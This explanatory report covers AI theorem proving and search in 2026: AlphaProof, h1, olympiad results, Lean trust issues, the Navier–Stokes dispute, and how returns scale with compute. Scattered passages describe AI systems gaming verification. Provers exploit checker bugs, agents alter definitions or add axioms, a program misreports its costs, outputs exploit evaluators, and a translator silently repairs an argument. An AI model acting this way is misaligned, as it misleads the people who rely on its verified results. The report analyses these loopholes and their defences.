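AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, two in algebra and one in number theory. Problem 6 was the hardest of the contest, and only five of the 609 contestants solved it. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, in geometry. Neither system solved Problem 3 or Problem 5, both in combinatorics. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, gave each solution the full seven points. The total of 28 was one point short of a gold medal.

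People translated all six problems into formal language by hand, even though DeepMind had built an automatic translator for training. Translation errors matter more in a contest, where they would mean solving the wrong problem, than in training, where they waste some computing. The three problems AlphaProof solved required an answer as well as a proof, and Wieser confirmed that their formal statements left the answer blank. In its acknowledgements, DeepMind mentions separate informal systems for "final answer determination", which may have suggested answers for AlphaProof to prove or disprove.

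Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each. DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. The announcement does not give the number of machines used, so readers cannot work out the search budget from these times.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 in 19 seconds once it had the formal statement. It uses a language model and a symbolic engine instead of Lean. The model proposes an extra point or line to add to the figure, and the engine works out everything that follows. For Problem 4, the model proposed a point that created several pairs of similar triangles. Gowers called such a construction well beyond what he had thought possible for a program at the time. In geometry, a good suggestion can leave only routine deductions, which a specialised engine makes very quickly.

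### Provers that write and repair whole proofs

Many later systems write a complete proof, submit it to Lean and, if it fails, revise it using error messages that show which line went wrong and which goals remain. *OProver* (2026) describes a language model that repairs its proofs this way over several rounds. The model also looks up similar proofs in a collection of 6.86 million that Lean has verified. The developers add its new proofs and successful repairs to this collection and retrain the model on them. OProver therefore learns from Lean's checks much as AlphaProof did, but it doesn't search a tree of single tactics.

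Other systems first divide the theorem into lemmas, which are smaller statements that together imply it. Goedel-Architect plans which lemmas depend on which and assigns each one to a separate agent, a language model that can use tools and act repeatedly on the results. If a lemma turns out to be too hard, the software can revise the plan, up to 16 times in one attempt. This division of labour is safe because Lean checks each proof exactly, so an agent can rely on another agent's verified lemma without reviewing it.

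AlphaProof became one component of a larger agent, AlphaProof Nexus. The full version of Nexus evolves proof sketches, rates them with language models, and uses AlphaProof and other provers to fill in the gaps. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that it resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic version that alternated between a language model and Lean solved the same nine Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest.

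### How much structure does the search need?

The success of that basic agent raises the question of whether elaborate workflows are worth building. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a system that prescribes neither a plan nor a division into lemmas. A general-purpose language model edits a Lean file. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns any errors and open goals. The model can also search Lean's library and test fragments of a proof. When it submits the file, separate software checks that it proves the original statement without extra assumptions or unfinished steps. If the proof fails, a language model summarizes what worked and what did not, and the loop continues until a proof passes or the money runs out.

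Using the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates at an estimated cost of $1.08 per problem, and Goedel-Architect solved 597 at an estimated $1.47. The agent Numina had needed a special workflow, a hint from another model and a budget of $1,000 for one hard problem from the 2025 Putnam. h1 solved the same problem with GPT-5.2 for $81.52.

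Moalla and colleagues connect these results with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods that use more computing eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Their experiments also show how much careful engineering still matters. AxProverBase, another simple loop, has the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. With the same model and a limit of $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69. Many of AxProverBase's attempts failed because they tried to load a part of the library that did not exist, an error that h1's design prevents.

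Persistence also helped. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, the coding agent Claude Code solved 63. With h1's Lean tools and prompt, it solved 73. The same model solved 83 inside h1, which doesn't let the model stop early or give up after a failed check.

h1's own developers made these comparisons. They found two problems that a specialised system solved and h1, using the same model, did not. One was an Erdős problem on which all 16 of h1's attempts ended because Lean timed out. The evidence still favours trying a strong general model in a simple loop before building anything more complicated.

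### Results and costs in 2026

The table lists recent results in Lean. Costs for h1 are the list price of the model calls. The first five rows come from Moalla and colleagues, and the last from the AlphaProof Nexus study.

| Problems | System | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Olympiad | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 | About $8 per problem |
| Putnam competitions | h1 with GPT-5.5, including retries | 672 of 672 | About $18 per problem |
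| Putnam competitions | Aleph Prover | 672 of 672 | About $74 per problem |
| FATE-X | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 of 100 | $38 per problem |
| Doctoral exam theorems (FormalQualBench) | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 of 23 | $26 per solved problem |
| Open Erdős problems | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 of 353 | A few hundred dollars per problem |

The Putnam problems no longer distinguish the best systems, because five had reported solving all 672 by the end of September 2026, according to a listing cited in *Numina Fuse* (2026). Solutions to old Putnam problems are also easy to find, and Moalla and colleagues say they cannot measure how many of them their models saw in training. The Olympiad result is better evidence of skill, because GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the 2026 contest.

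Costs have also fallen steeply. AlphaProof had proved 50 of 100 research-level statements with known solutions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model that is not a specialised prover, matched that in h1 with an estimated limit of 30 cents per problem, and proved 64 at about $5 per problem.

Open problems remain much harder. Moalla and colleagues tried 236 problems listed as open and settled eight, a success rate of about 3 per cent, similar to that of AlphaProof Nexus on the Erdős problems. The eight include a variant of an Erdős problem and three conjectures about number sequences. Some successful attempts needed far more work than any contest problem, with up to 95 hours of activity or 7,124 lines of proof.

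### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

In 2025, general-purpose models reached a gold-medal score without Lean. An experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 35 points, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Former medallists recruited for the purpose graded OpenAI's proofs, while Gemini's score was officially certified.

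In 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI models had earned perfect scores of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which only seven of the 666 human contestants matched. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, and that the rules forbade human help, including choosing among several solutions. The companies have not published enough detail for outsiders to compare how much computing they used. An investor also reported perfect scores for four other models, but Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) says that AI agents graded those, rather than the Olympiad's organisers.

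As these cases show, a proof in ordinary language needs a grader. Experts can grade six solutions, but not the thousands of attempts that a search produces. *MaxProof*, from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, uses a trained model as the grader instead. This verifier guides both the training of the prover and an evolutionary search over its proofs, and the company claims scores above the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 Olympiad. Such a verifier is a proxy evaluator. It avoids the need to write everything in Lean, but it can pass a convincing proof that contains a mistake.

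### What Lean still adds

Even systems that finish with a proof in Lean now do much of their searching by reasoning in ordinary language. Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 Putnam problems with different amounts of reasoning before each action. With a lot of reasoning rather than a little, it solved 99 problems instead of 89, at a cost of $5.34 each instead of $20.63, and submitted far fewer attempts to Lean. AlphaProof had to search through formal steps, whereas a newer model can often work out the argument first and then use Lean to find and repair the gaps.

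Sometimes one system finds a proof and another formalizes it. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, translated them into Lean. The formalization established that the proofs were correct, but not that they were new or important. One of the problems had appeared in a Chinese team selection test in 2012, and others were solved with known methods.

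*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that did the same kind of translation for two research papers whose main proofs AI had helped to find. The system formalised seven theorems, which required Lean proofs of 258 lemmas and theorems in total. Formalisation is most useful when a machine has found the proof, because there may be no human author who has thought through every step. OpenAI also published Lean versions of some of its results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* in October 2026.

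Lean can also make a proof useful to people who don't understand it. When DeepMind announced AlphaProof, the mathematician Kim Morrison argued in the discussion with Wieser that researchers often wonder whether a small statement is true before building on it, and that a reliable "yes" would help even if nobody could follow the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard was more doubtful, because Olympiad problems need only a small set of techniques, and Lean lacked the definitions needed to state the interesting conjectures in Buzzard's field. Results since then support Morrison on small, self-contained statements, but Buzzard's objection still applies where definitions are missing, because a system can't search for a formal proof of a theorem until someone has stated it in Lean.

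## How far can a machine-checked proof be trusted?

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses, as long as the kernel that checks finished proofs is sound. An accepted proof can still fail to settle the intended problem if the checking software has a bug, the proof uses an extra axiom, a definition has been altered, or the formal statement does not express that problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces most defects in published collections of Lean problems to the formal statement.

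### Bugs in the checking software

A kernel bug would be the most serious failure, because it could let someone prove a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel is small so that people can inspect it, and programmers have written independent checkers that can recheck a proof.

The software around the kernel is much larger and has already let false successes through. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the `apply?` tactic could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the ordinary kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this failure in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning. Such training rewards whatever the software accepts, so a prover can learn to trigger a bug that its developers do not know about.

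Another tactic, `native_decide`, proves a statement by compiling a program and running it. The proof then depends on the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have led to "proofs" of `False`, the statement that is never true.

### Added axioms and altered definitions

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean depends on three standard axioms, and the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a given theorem uses. If a file declares the target theorem as an axiom, a one-line proof can cite that axiom.

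A proof can rely on an unproved statement by accident. Benchmark authors usually write `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, after each unsolved problem. Lean then lets later code cite the statement as if someone had proved it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which records a statement without letting later code cite it.

An altered definition is harder to notice, because the text of the theorem stays the same. Suppose a file defines `Special p` to mean that p is prime, and the target theorem is that `Special p` and `Special (p + 2)` both hold for arbitrarily large p. This is the twin prime conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove for more than a century. If an agent changes the definition of `Special p` to mean that p is odd, the theorem becomes trivial. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov,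 Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) lists altered definitions, weakened statements and added axioms as loopholes open to any agent that can edit its own files.

### Statements that do not mean what they seem to mean

A formal statement can also be wrong from the start. Lean requires functions such as division to return a value for every input, so its library sets any number divided by zero to 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, which makes 2 − 3 equal to 0. Two short theorems show the effect:

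```
theorem zero_reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩

theorem subtract_then_add (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a := sorry
```

The theorem `zero_reciprocal` states that some real number x has 1/x = 0. No such number exists in ordinary mathematics, but Lean accepts x = 0. The theorem `subtract_then_add` looks harmless because it is true for integers, but it is false for natural numbers, where a = 2 and b = 3 give 0 + 3 = 3 instead of 2. A search would "solve" `zero_reciprocal` immediately and could use its whole budget on `subtract_then_add` with no chance of success.

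*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a subtler example. In a simple version, a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Every natural number is the sum of itself and 0, so neither n nor r exists. But Lean's library returns 0 as the least element of an empty set of natural numbers, so in Lean n is 0, r is 1, and the statement passes the check. A faithful translator should have refused to translate the passage.

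Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always tell when it should refuse to translate a text. In general, it would have to settle questions about polynomial equations that are undecidable even for a machine that could solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Human translators cannot settle all of these questions either. The proof rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but it gives little indication of how often translators fail on ordinary mathematics.

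### Defects in formal benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors in five widely used benchmarks. They ran automatic checks on 13 released versions, which contain 10,318 problems, counting duplicates. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero and 796 about subtraction of natural numbers. For 398 of the findings, the software also produced a certificate that the statement was unprovable or vacuous. A vacuous statement is trivially true because its assumptions can never all hold.

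These counts do not give an error rate. The same defect can appear in several copies of a benchmark, and one benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398 certified defects, mostly because its files contain axioms. Many warnings are false alarms. When a language model reread the flagged code in ProverBench, it removed 35 per cent of the warnings without losing any confirmed defect. Automatic checks also miss sensible statements that differ from the original problem.

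Defects can lower a prover's score as well as raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected the statements of 20 problems with certified defects, on which two provers had scored zero. One prover then solved three and the other solved two. When they tested provers on a repaired version of the ProofNet benchmark, however, scores fell because the repairs had restored conditions that made the problems harder. An early version of a CombiBench problem had contradictory assumptions, so a prover could finish it with `exfalso`, the tactic described in the previous section.

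Small differences between provers on such benchmarks therefore mean little. But if a system solves all 672 Putnam problems, every one of those formal statements must be provable, though some may still be easier than the original problems.

Errors of this kind matter more for open problems, where nobody knows how hard the correct statement should be to prove. The prover Aristotle proved a weaker version of Erdős Problem 124 than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistake in the formal statement until the proof turned out to be trivial. The formal statement of another Erdős problem required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. When a search runs over hundreds of open problems, the badly stated ones are more likely than the rest to yield quick proofs, so surprisingly easy successes deserve the closest reading.

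### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Even if the formal statement is right, a Lean proof may not confirm the written proof published with it. This became a public issue in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth can break down.

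OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth external force. Its speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its energy stays finite. The official problem has four versions, A to D. OpenAI claims to have established C and D, which assert a breakdown, but does not claim the prize. About 10,000 AI agents running at once reached the argument 88 hours after the project began, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. The company also published a Lean proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down without any external force.

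The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that anyone can check the Lean proof by machine and so need not take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. That is true of the theorem, but the check covers OpenAI's dense 166-page paper only if the paper and the Lean proof contain the same argument.

Bastounis and colleagues show with a school-level problem how the two can come apart. The theorem says that

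p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof based on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to put that argument into Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and Lean confirmed it, but the written proof is still wrong. If software keeps revising a translation until Lean accepts it, repairing the argument counts as success just as much as translating it.

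They then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found two clear mismatches. One concerns a lemma about the equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional torus, where N takes a derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the size of the solution φ and its first m derivatives by a constant times the size of F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The Lean version needs m + 5 derivatives of F. Both proofs sum contributions from waves of every frequency k. In the paper, these contributions shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses a sum whose terms shrink like an inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative.

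The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which helps prove that two solutions must be the same. The Lean bound includes an extra quantity that measures how steeply the difference between the solutions varies in space. The Lean bound is also proved differently.

Neither mismatch shows that the theorem is false or that the paper contains an error, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that either does. The extra derivative may be harmless, because F is smooth and therefore has derivatives of every order. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If OpenAI is right, the Lean check covers only one of the proofs, and mathematicians still have to referee the paper in the usual way.

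### What outsiders have confirmed

Mathematicians believe that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Less is known about the 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, which OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Outsiders can rerun the Lean files quickly, but someone also has to compare each formal statement with the problem it is supposed to express. It is unclear how many of the 722 have been checked this way.

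The clearest outside confirmation concerns a later result. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well founded. Proving this is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI compared the Lean formalisation, about a million lines of code, with the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. The committee published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members did not claim to understand fully.

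OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain logic problems must be. The Lean proof is public, and two of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are examining the result. They and a colleague stressed in an open letter that their participation does not certify the result, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*.

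Two more claims came on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a Lean proof, written with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a paper claiming that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an external force. OpenAI's proof had not shown this.

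Press accounts differ on how far the proofs had been checked. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on 22 November that specialists had certified the Riemann proof. Three days later, the newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the two teams had yet announced checking whether either formal statement matched the real problem. Both accounts could be right if the specialists reran the code without reviewing the formal statement. The new Navier–Stokes proof also depended on a numerical certificate that its authors had not released.

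### Freezing the specification and checking again

Researchers can block many of these failures by fixing the specification before a search begins. In their work on quantum programs, Shirobokov and colleagues write a Lean file with the definitions and target theorems, and leave placeholders for the agents to fill in. The agents can edit their own copies freely. When they submit a solution, a separate program compares it with the original file using Lean Comparator, a tool from the Lean community, and confirms that the target theorems, the definitions they depend on and the list of allowed axioms have not changed.

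Comparator also rejects risky tactics such as `native_decide`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that Comparator does not address some faults in the underlying software, such as the `apply?` bug, so users should also run a corrected version of Lean. For claims about open problems, Rute suggested publishing challenge files that Comparator can read and that import only Mathlib, Lean's main library. Everyone would then have the same clear target, and readers would not have to search the author's private definitions for an error.

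A frozen specification can still be wrong, and Comparator will enforce it anyway, so people need to read the statement and every definition it depends on. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from quantum computing. An agent has to show that three basic gates can swap two quantum bits. It proves that some circuit performs the swap, then proves separately that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1. Lean accepts both proofs, but neither shows that the circuit uses three gates. The paper's framework prevents this by requiring the proof of correctness and the resource count to refer to the same execution of the same algorithm.

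This reading can be a small part of the whole. The proof for a quantum attack on a widely used form of encryption runs to 309,481 lines, including the library modules it imports. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reviewer must read 0.09 per cent of them, or roughly 280 lines, once someone has audited the shared framework. A reviewer who does not trust the framework must read 1.41 per cent, or about 4,400 lines. These figures don't measure reviewing time, and a specialist can take a long time to assess a single line of a definition.

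AI can help with the review but cannot yet replace it. On a test set of 92 problems, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 caught 91 per cent of the errors in formal statements, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were right. That makes it useful for deciding what people should read first.

In a larger project in spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It mainly used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books. All the code had passed Lean's check, and Meta had counted 56 per cent of the book's target statements as formalised, but this reader could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error.

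### What a correct proof leaves undone

Most discussion of AI in mathematics is about how good the systems will become. In his July 2026 talk "Mathematics in the Age of AI" at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that mathematicians also need to ask a philosophical question about the goals and values of their field (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026).

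The question is practical because people can now use Lean to confirm a theorem without learning why it is true. Until recently, they could check a proof only by following its reasoning, which also taught them something about why the theorem was true. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the AlphaEvolve studies, thinks the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Alpöge admits to not yet being an expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out.

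In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a statement that calls solving problems a "tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding. In this report's terms, they regard even a perfect proof checker as a proxy evaluator. An engineer who needs to know that an algorithm is correct may need only the theorem. But mathematicians want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely because its ideas might solve other problems, and they are unlikely to find those ideas by reading millions of lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues worry more that people might accept a wrong written proof because a different proof passed in Lean, and then build on ideas that do not work.

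## How much does more search buy on a single problem?

The benefit of extra computing depends on the evaluator's output. When the output is pass or fail, as with a proof checker, more tries raise the chance that at least one passes. More tries also raise the best score found when the output is a score, as with the circle-packing check. If the tries are independent and come from the same generator, each case follows a simple law from probability theory.

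### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p. Then k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is 9.5 per cent in a thousand tries, 63 per cent in ten thousand, and about 99 per cent in 46,000. For small p, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−pk), which depends only on the product of p and k. A model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each try therefore needs a tenth as many tries for the same chance of success.

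In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues studied repeated sampling as a way to use more computing at inference time. Later work on search often treats repeated sampling as a baseline to improve on.

The curve looks different for a collection of problems because p varies among them. Suppose the values of p are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to one. A search with k tries solves most problems whose p is above 1/k and few of the others, so each tenfold increase in tries solves roughly another sixth of the collection. The total rises steadily, but it doesn't show which problem will be solved next.

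### The best of many scores

Now suppose scores follow a normal distribution. The best of k tries lies near the score that only one try in k exceeds. Because the tail of the distribution shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean, that score rises only about as fast as √(2 ln k). Calculated exactly, the expected best score is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 tries, 3.9 for 10,000 tries, and 4.9 for a million tries.

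Going from 10,000 tries to a million therefore gains one standard deviation. A better model, prompt or starting program that raises the average score by that much gives the same gain without the 990,000 extra tries.

### When these laws fail

More tries don't help if p is zero for the generator in use. The model may be unable to generate a necessary idea, or the search may exclude the answer from the start. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gives an example from an uncertainty inequality, a mathematical problem in which lower values are better. Three search methods, each with a budget of $20, all improved the published bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem to make it easier to optimise and to allow a larger class of functions. With the same budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about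 20 times as large. More search within the old formulation would probably have added very little.

Tries can also be correlated. Suppose a prompt contains a hint that has an even chance of being misleading. If it is misleading, every try fails; otherwise, each try succeeds with probability 2 in 10,000. A single try then succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000, as before, but no number of tries can raise the chance of success above 50 per cent. Changing the prompt, the model or the starting program would help more than further tries.

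Both laws can also underestimate the gains from search, because they ignore improvements that build on one another. Suppose that each edit to a program changes its score by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the software tries 100 edits at each step and keeps the best, it gains about 2.5s per step, or 500s over 200 steps. If it instead applied the same 20,000 edits separately to the original program, the best would gain only about 4s. Real searches gain much less than 500s because improvements get harder to find, and the shortfall depends on the problem.

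### Many short runs or a few long ones?

With a fixed search budget, more runs (width) mean fewer steps in each (depth). In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared width and depth for three evolutionary systems: OpenEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its rule for choosing earlier programs; and AdaEvolve, which adjusts its search to recent progress. Two of the five tasks were mathematical: packing circles, and placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible (the Heilbronn problem). The other three came from computer engineering: scheduling requests to language-model servers (PRISM), planning cheap data transfers between cloud regions (Cloudcast) and ordering database transactions.

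The researchers ran each system on each task 40 times, with 200 iterations per run, always using GPT-5 mini. They then used the logs to calculate the expected best score for every smaller combination of runs and iterations. The table shows their results for the mathematical tasks, with 200 iterations per run.

| System | Circles, 1 run | Circles, 40 runs | Heilbronn, 1 run | Heilbronn, 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
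| EvoX | 2.6141 | 2.6360 | 0.02955 | 0.03523 |
| OpenEvolve | 2.5472 | 2.6234 | 0.02931 | 0.03388 |
| AdaEvolve | 2.6137 | 2.6358 | 0.03039 | 0.03498 |

On circle packing, EvoX runs average well below the old human record of 2.634, but the best of 40 runs matches the current record to four decimal places. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve leads when each system gets one run, but EvoX leads when each gets 40. The ranking can change because the expected best of 40 normally distributed results is about 2.2 standard deviations above their mean, so a system with a lower average can overtake if its runs vary more. Published comparisons usually use one to three runs per method, so the method that scores best in them may not be the best one for someone who can do more runs.

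EvoX's lead on the Heilbronn problem at 40 runs is less than 1 per cent and is based only on the best run of each system, so another 40 runs might reverse the order again. The reversal on Cloudcast was larger, with EvoX moving from last to first, but the same team later found that the leading EvoX program on that task had misreported its costs.

The best split between width and depth also varied. Given about 800 proposed programs on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. This difference matters less because PRISM scores barely changed. EvoX scored 26.254 with one full run and 26.256 with 40, so even a poor split would hardly have lowered its score.

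Oved and colleagues recommend making several runs and choosing the depth separately for each system and task. They also say that nobody yet knows how to predict the best split between runs and depth without first trying different combinations. On a new problem, part of the computing budget therefore has to go toward testing them.

### How much does evolution add to independent sampling?

Researchers usually compare evolutionary search with independent sampling by giving both the same number of programs. This favours evolution, because its prompts include earlier programs and so take more computation to process. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues measured both methods in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. One evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while one independent sample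 used 4,000 to 6,000. Sampling therefore gets roughly six times as many tries for the same number of tokens.

The researchers repeated the comparison on the same five tasks and removed programs that had exploited the evaluators, including a transaction schedule that left out most of the transactions. With the same number of tokens, evolution did at most 5 per cent better than independent sampling on 12 of the 15 pairs of system and task, and slightly worse on one of those 12. On the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it did 23 to 28 per cent better.

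Counting tokens instead of programs reduced evolution's mean advantage only slightly, from 9 per cent to 7 per cent. A likely reason is that, under the law for best scores, going from 1,300 samples to 8,000 adds only about half a standard deviation. The last doubling of the number of samples added nothing on circle packing and 3.6 per cent on Cloudcast, where it helped most.

The results have three important limits:

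- **The budget was short for evolution.** The comparison stopped when the independent samples ran out, at 28 to 48 million tokens. Evolution had used only about a fifth of its logged work by then and was still improving, so the margins are lower bounds.
- **The model matters.** With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution's margins on the two mathematical tasks were similar to those with GPT-5 mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three engineering tasks, evolution won by 30 per cent on average, and by 53 to 59 per cent on Cloudcast.
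- **A small percentage can decide a record.** Two of the three systems beat sampling by about 4 per cent on circle packing. That puts the best independent sample near 2.53, far below the old human record, which AlphaEvolve had beaten by less than 0.1 per cent.

Independent sampling can do much better with another model. Gideoni and colleagues reached 2.632 on the same packing problem with $20 of samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, again at $20 per problem. One method was independent sampling. The other generated programs in batches and showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the batch method did so on six.

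The comparison used the same minimal prompt for every method, because hints can make a system look more efficient than it is. ShinkaEvolve reached its published packing score in all three runs with its usual expert prompt, but in only one of three with the minimal prompt. The comparison's main weakness is that the budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and the 40-run experiments show how unreliable a single run can be. On the kissing-number problem in 11 dimensions, all three low-budget methods stopped at 438 spheres or fewer, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

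Elaborate evolutionary search is therefore hard to justify before trying something simpler. Feedback from earlier attempts may still help, since the batch method uses it and did better overall than independent sampling.

### Spending the same budget better

The steps within a search also differ in price, so a controller that counts only improvements can waste much of its budget. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, illustrate this with two steps that both raise a score by 0.03, one of which costs six times as much as the other. They also prove how bad the waste can get. Suppose that a search can pursue K lines of work. Every step on any line brings the same gain, but one line is cheap and the others cost κ times as much per step. A controller that ignores cost has no way to recognise the cheap line. With a large budget, its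 expected gain in the worst case is at most

1/K + 1/κ

of the best possible gain. With ten lines and a tenfold difference in cost, that is 20 per cent. Their own controller, CostAda, divides progress by its cost. In their tests with two models on eight benchmarks, it reached the best rival's final score with at most half the budget in 13 of 16 cases.

Another way to save money is to use an expensive model only occasionally. In *SPECEVO* (Hieu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), cheap models write most of the candidates and summarise what has failed, while a stronger model steps in at intervals to combine good programs or propose a new approach. The paper reports results at least as good as those of systems that use the strong model throughout, while spending up to 80 per cent less on model calls. Both papers test their developers' own systems. Even so, two searches that cost the same may have done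 very different amounts of useful work.

### Why more machines cannot always save time

A search budget says nothing about how soon the answer will arrive. Because the steps within a run must follow one another, a run of d steps takes

d × (g + e),

where g is the time to generate a candidate and e is the time to evaluate it. With 200 steps and one-hour evaluations, the evaluations alone take 200 hours, or more than eight days. A thousand times as many machines could carry out a thousand such runs in those eight days, but could not finish one run in twelve minutes.

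Extra machines can shorten the wait by testing more edits at each step. In the simple model above, 200 steps with 100 edits each gained 500s. With 10,000 edits at each step, the gain per step rises from 2.5s to 3.9s, so the search needs about 130 steps, or five and a half days, to gain the same amount. Using a hundred times as many machines therefore reduces the time by only about a third and increases the number of evaluations 65-fold.

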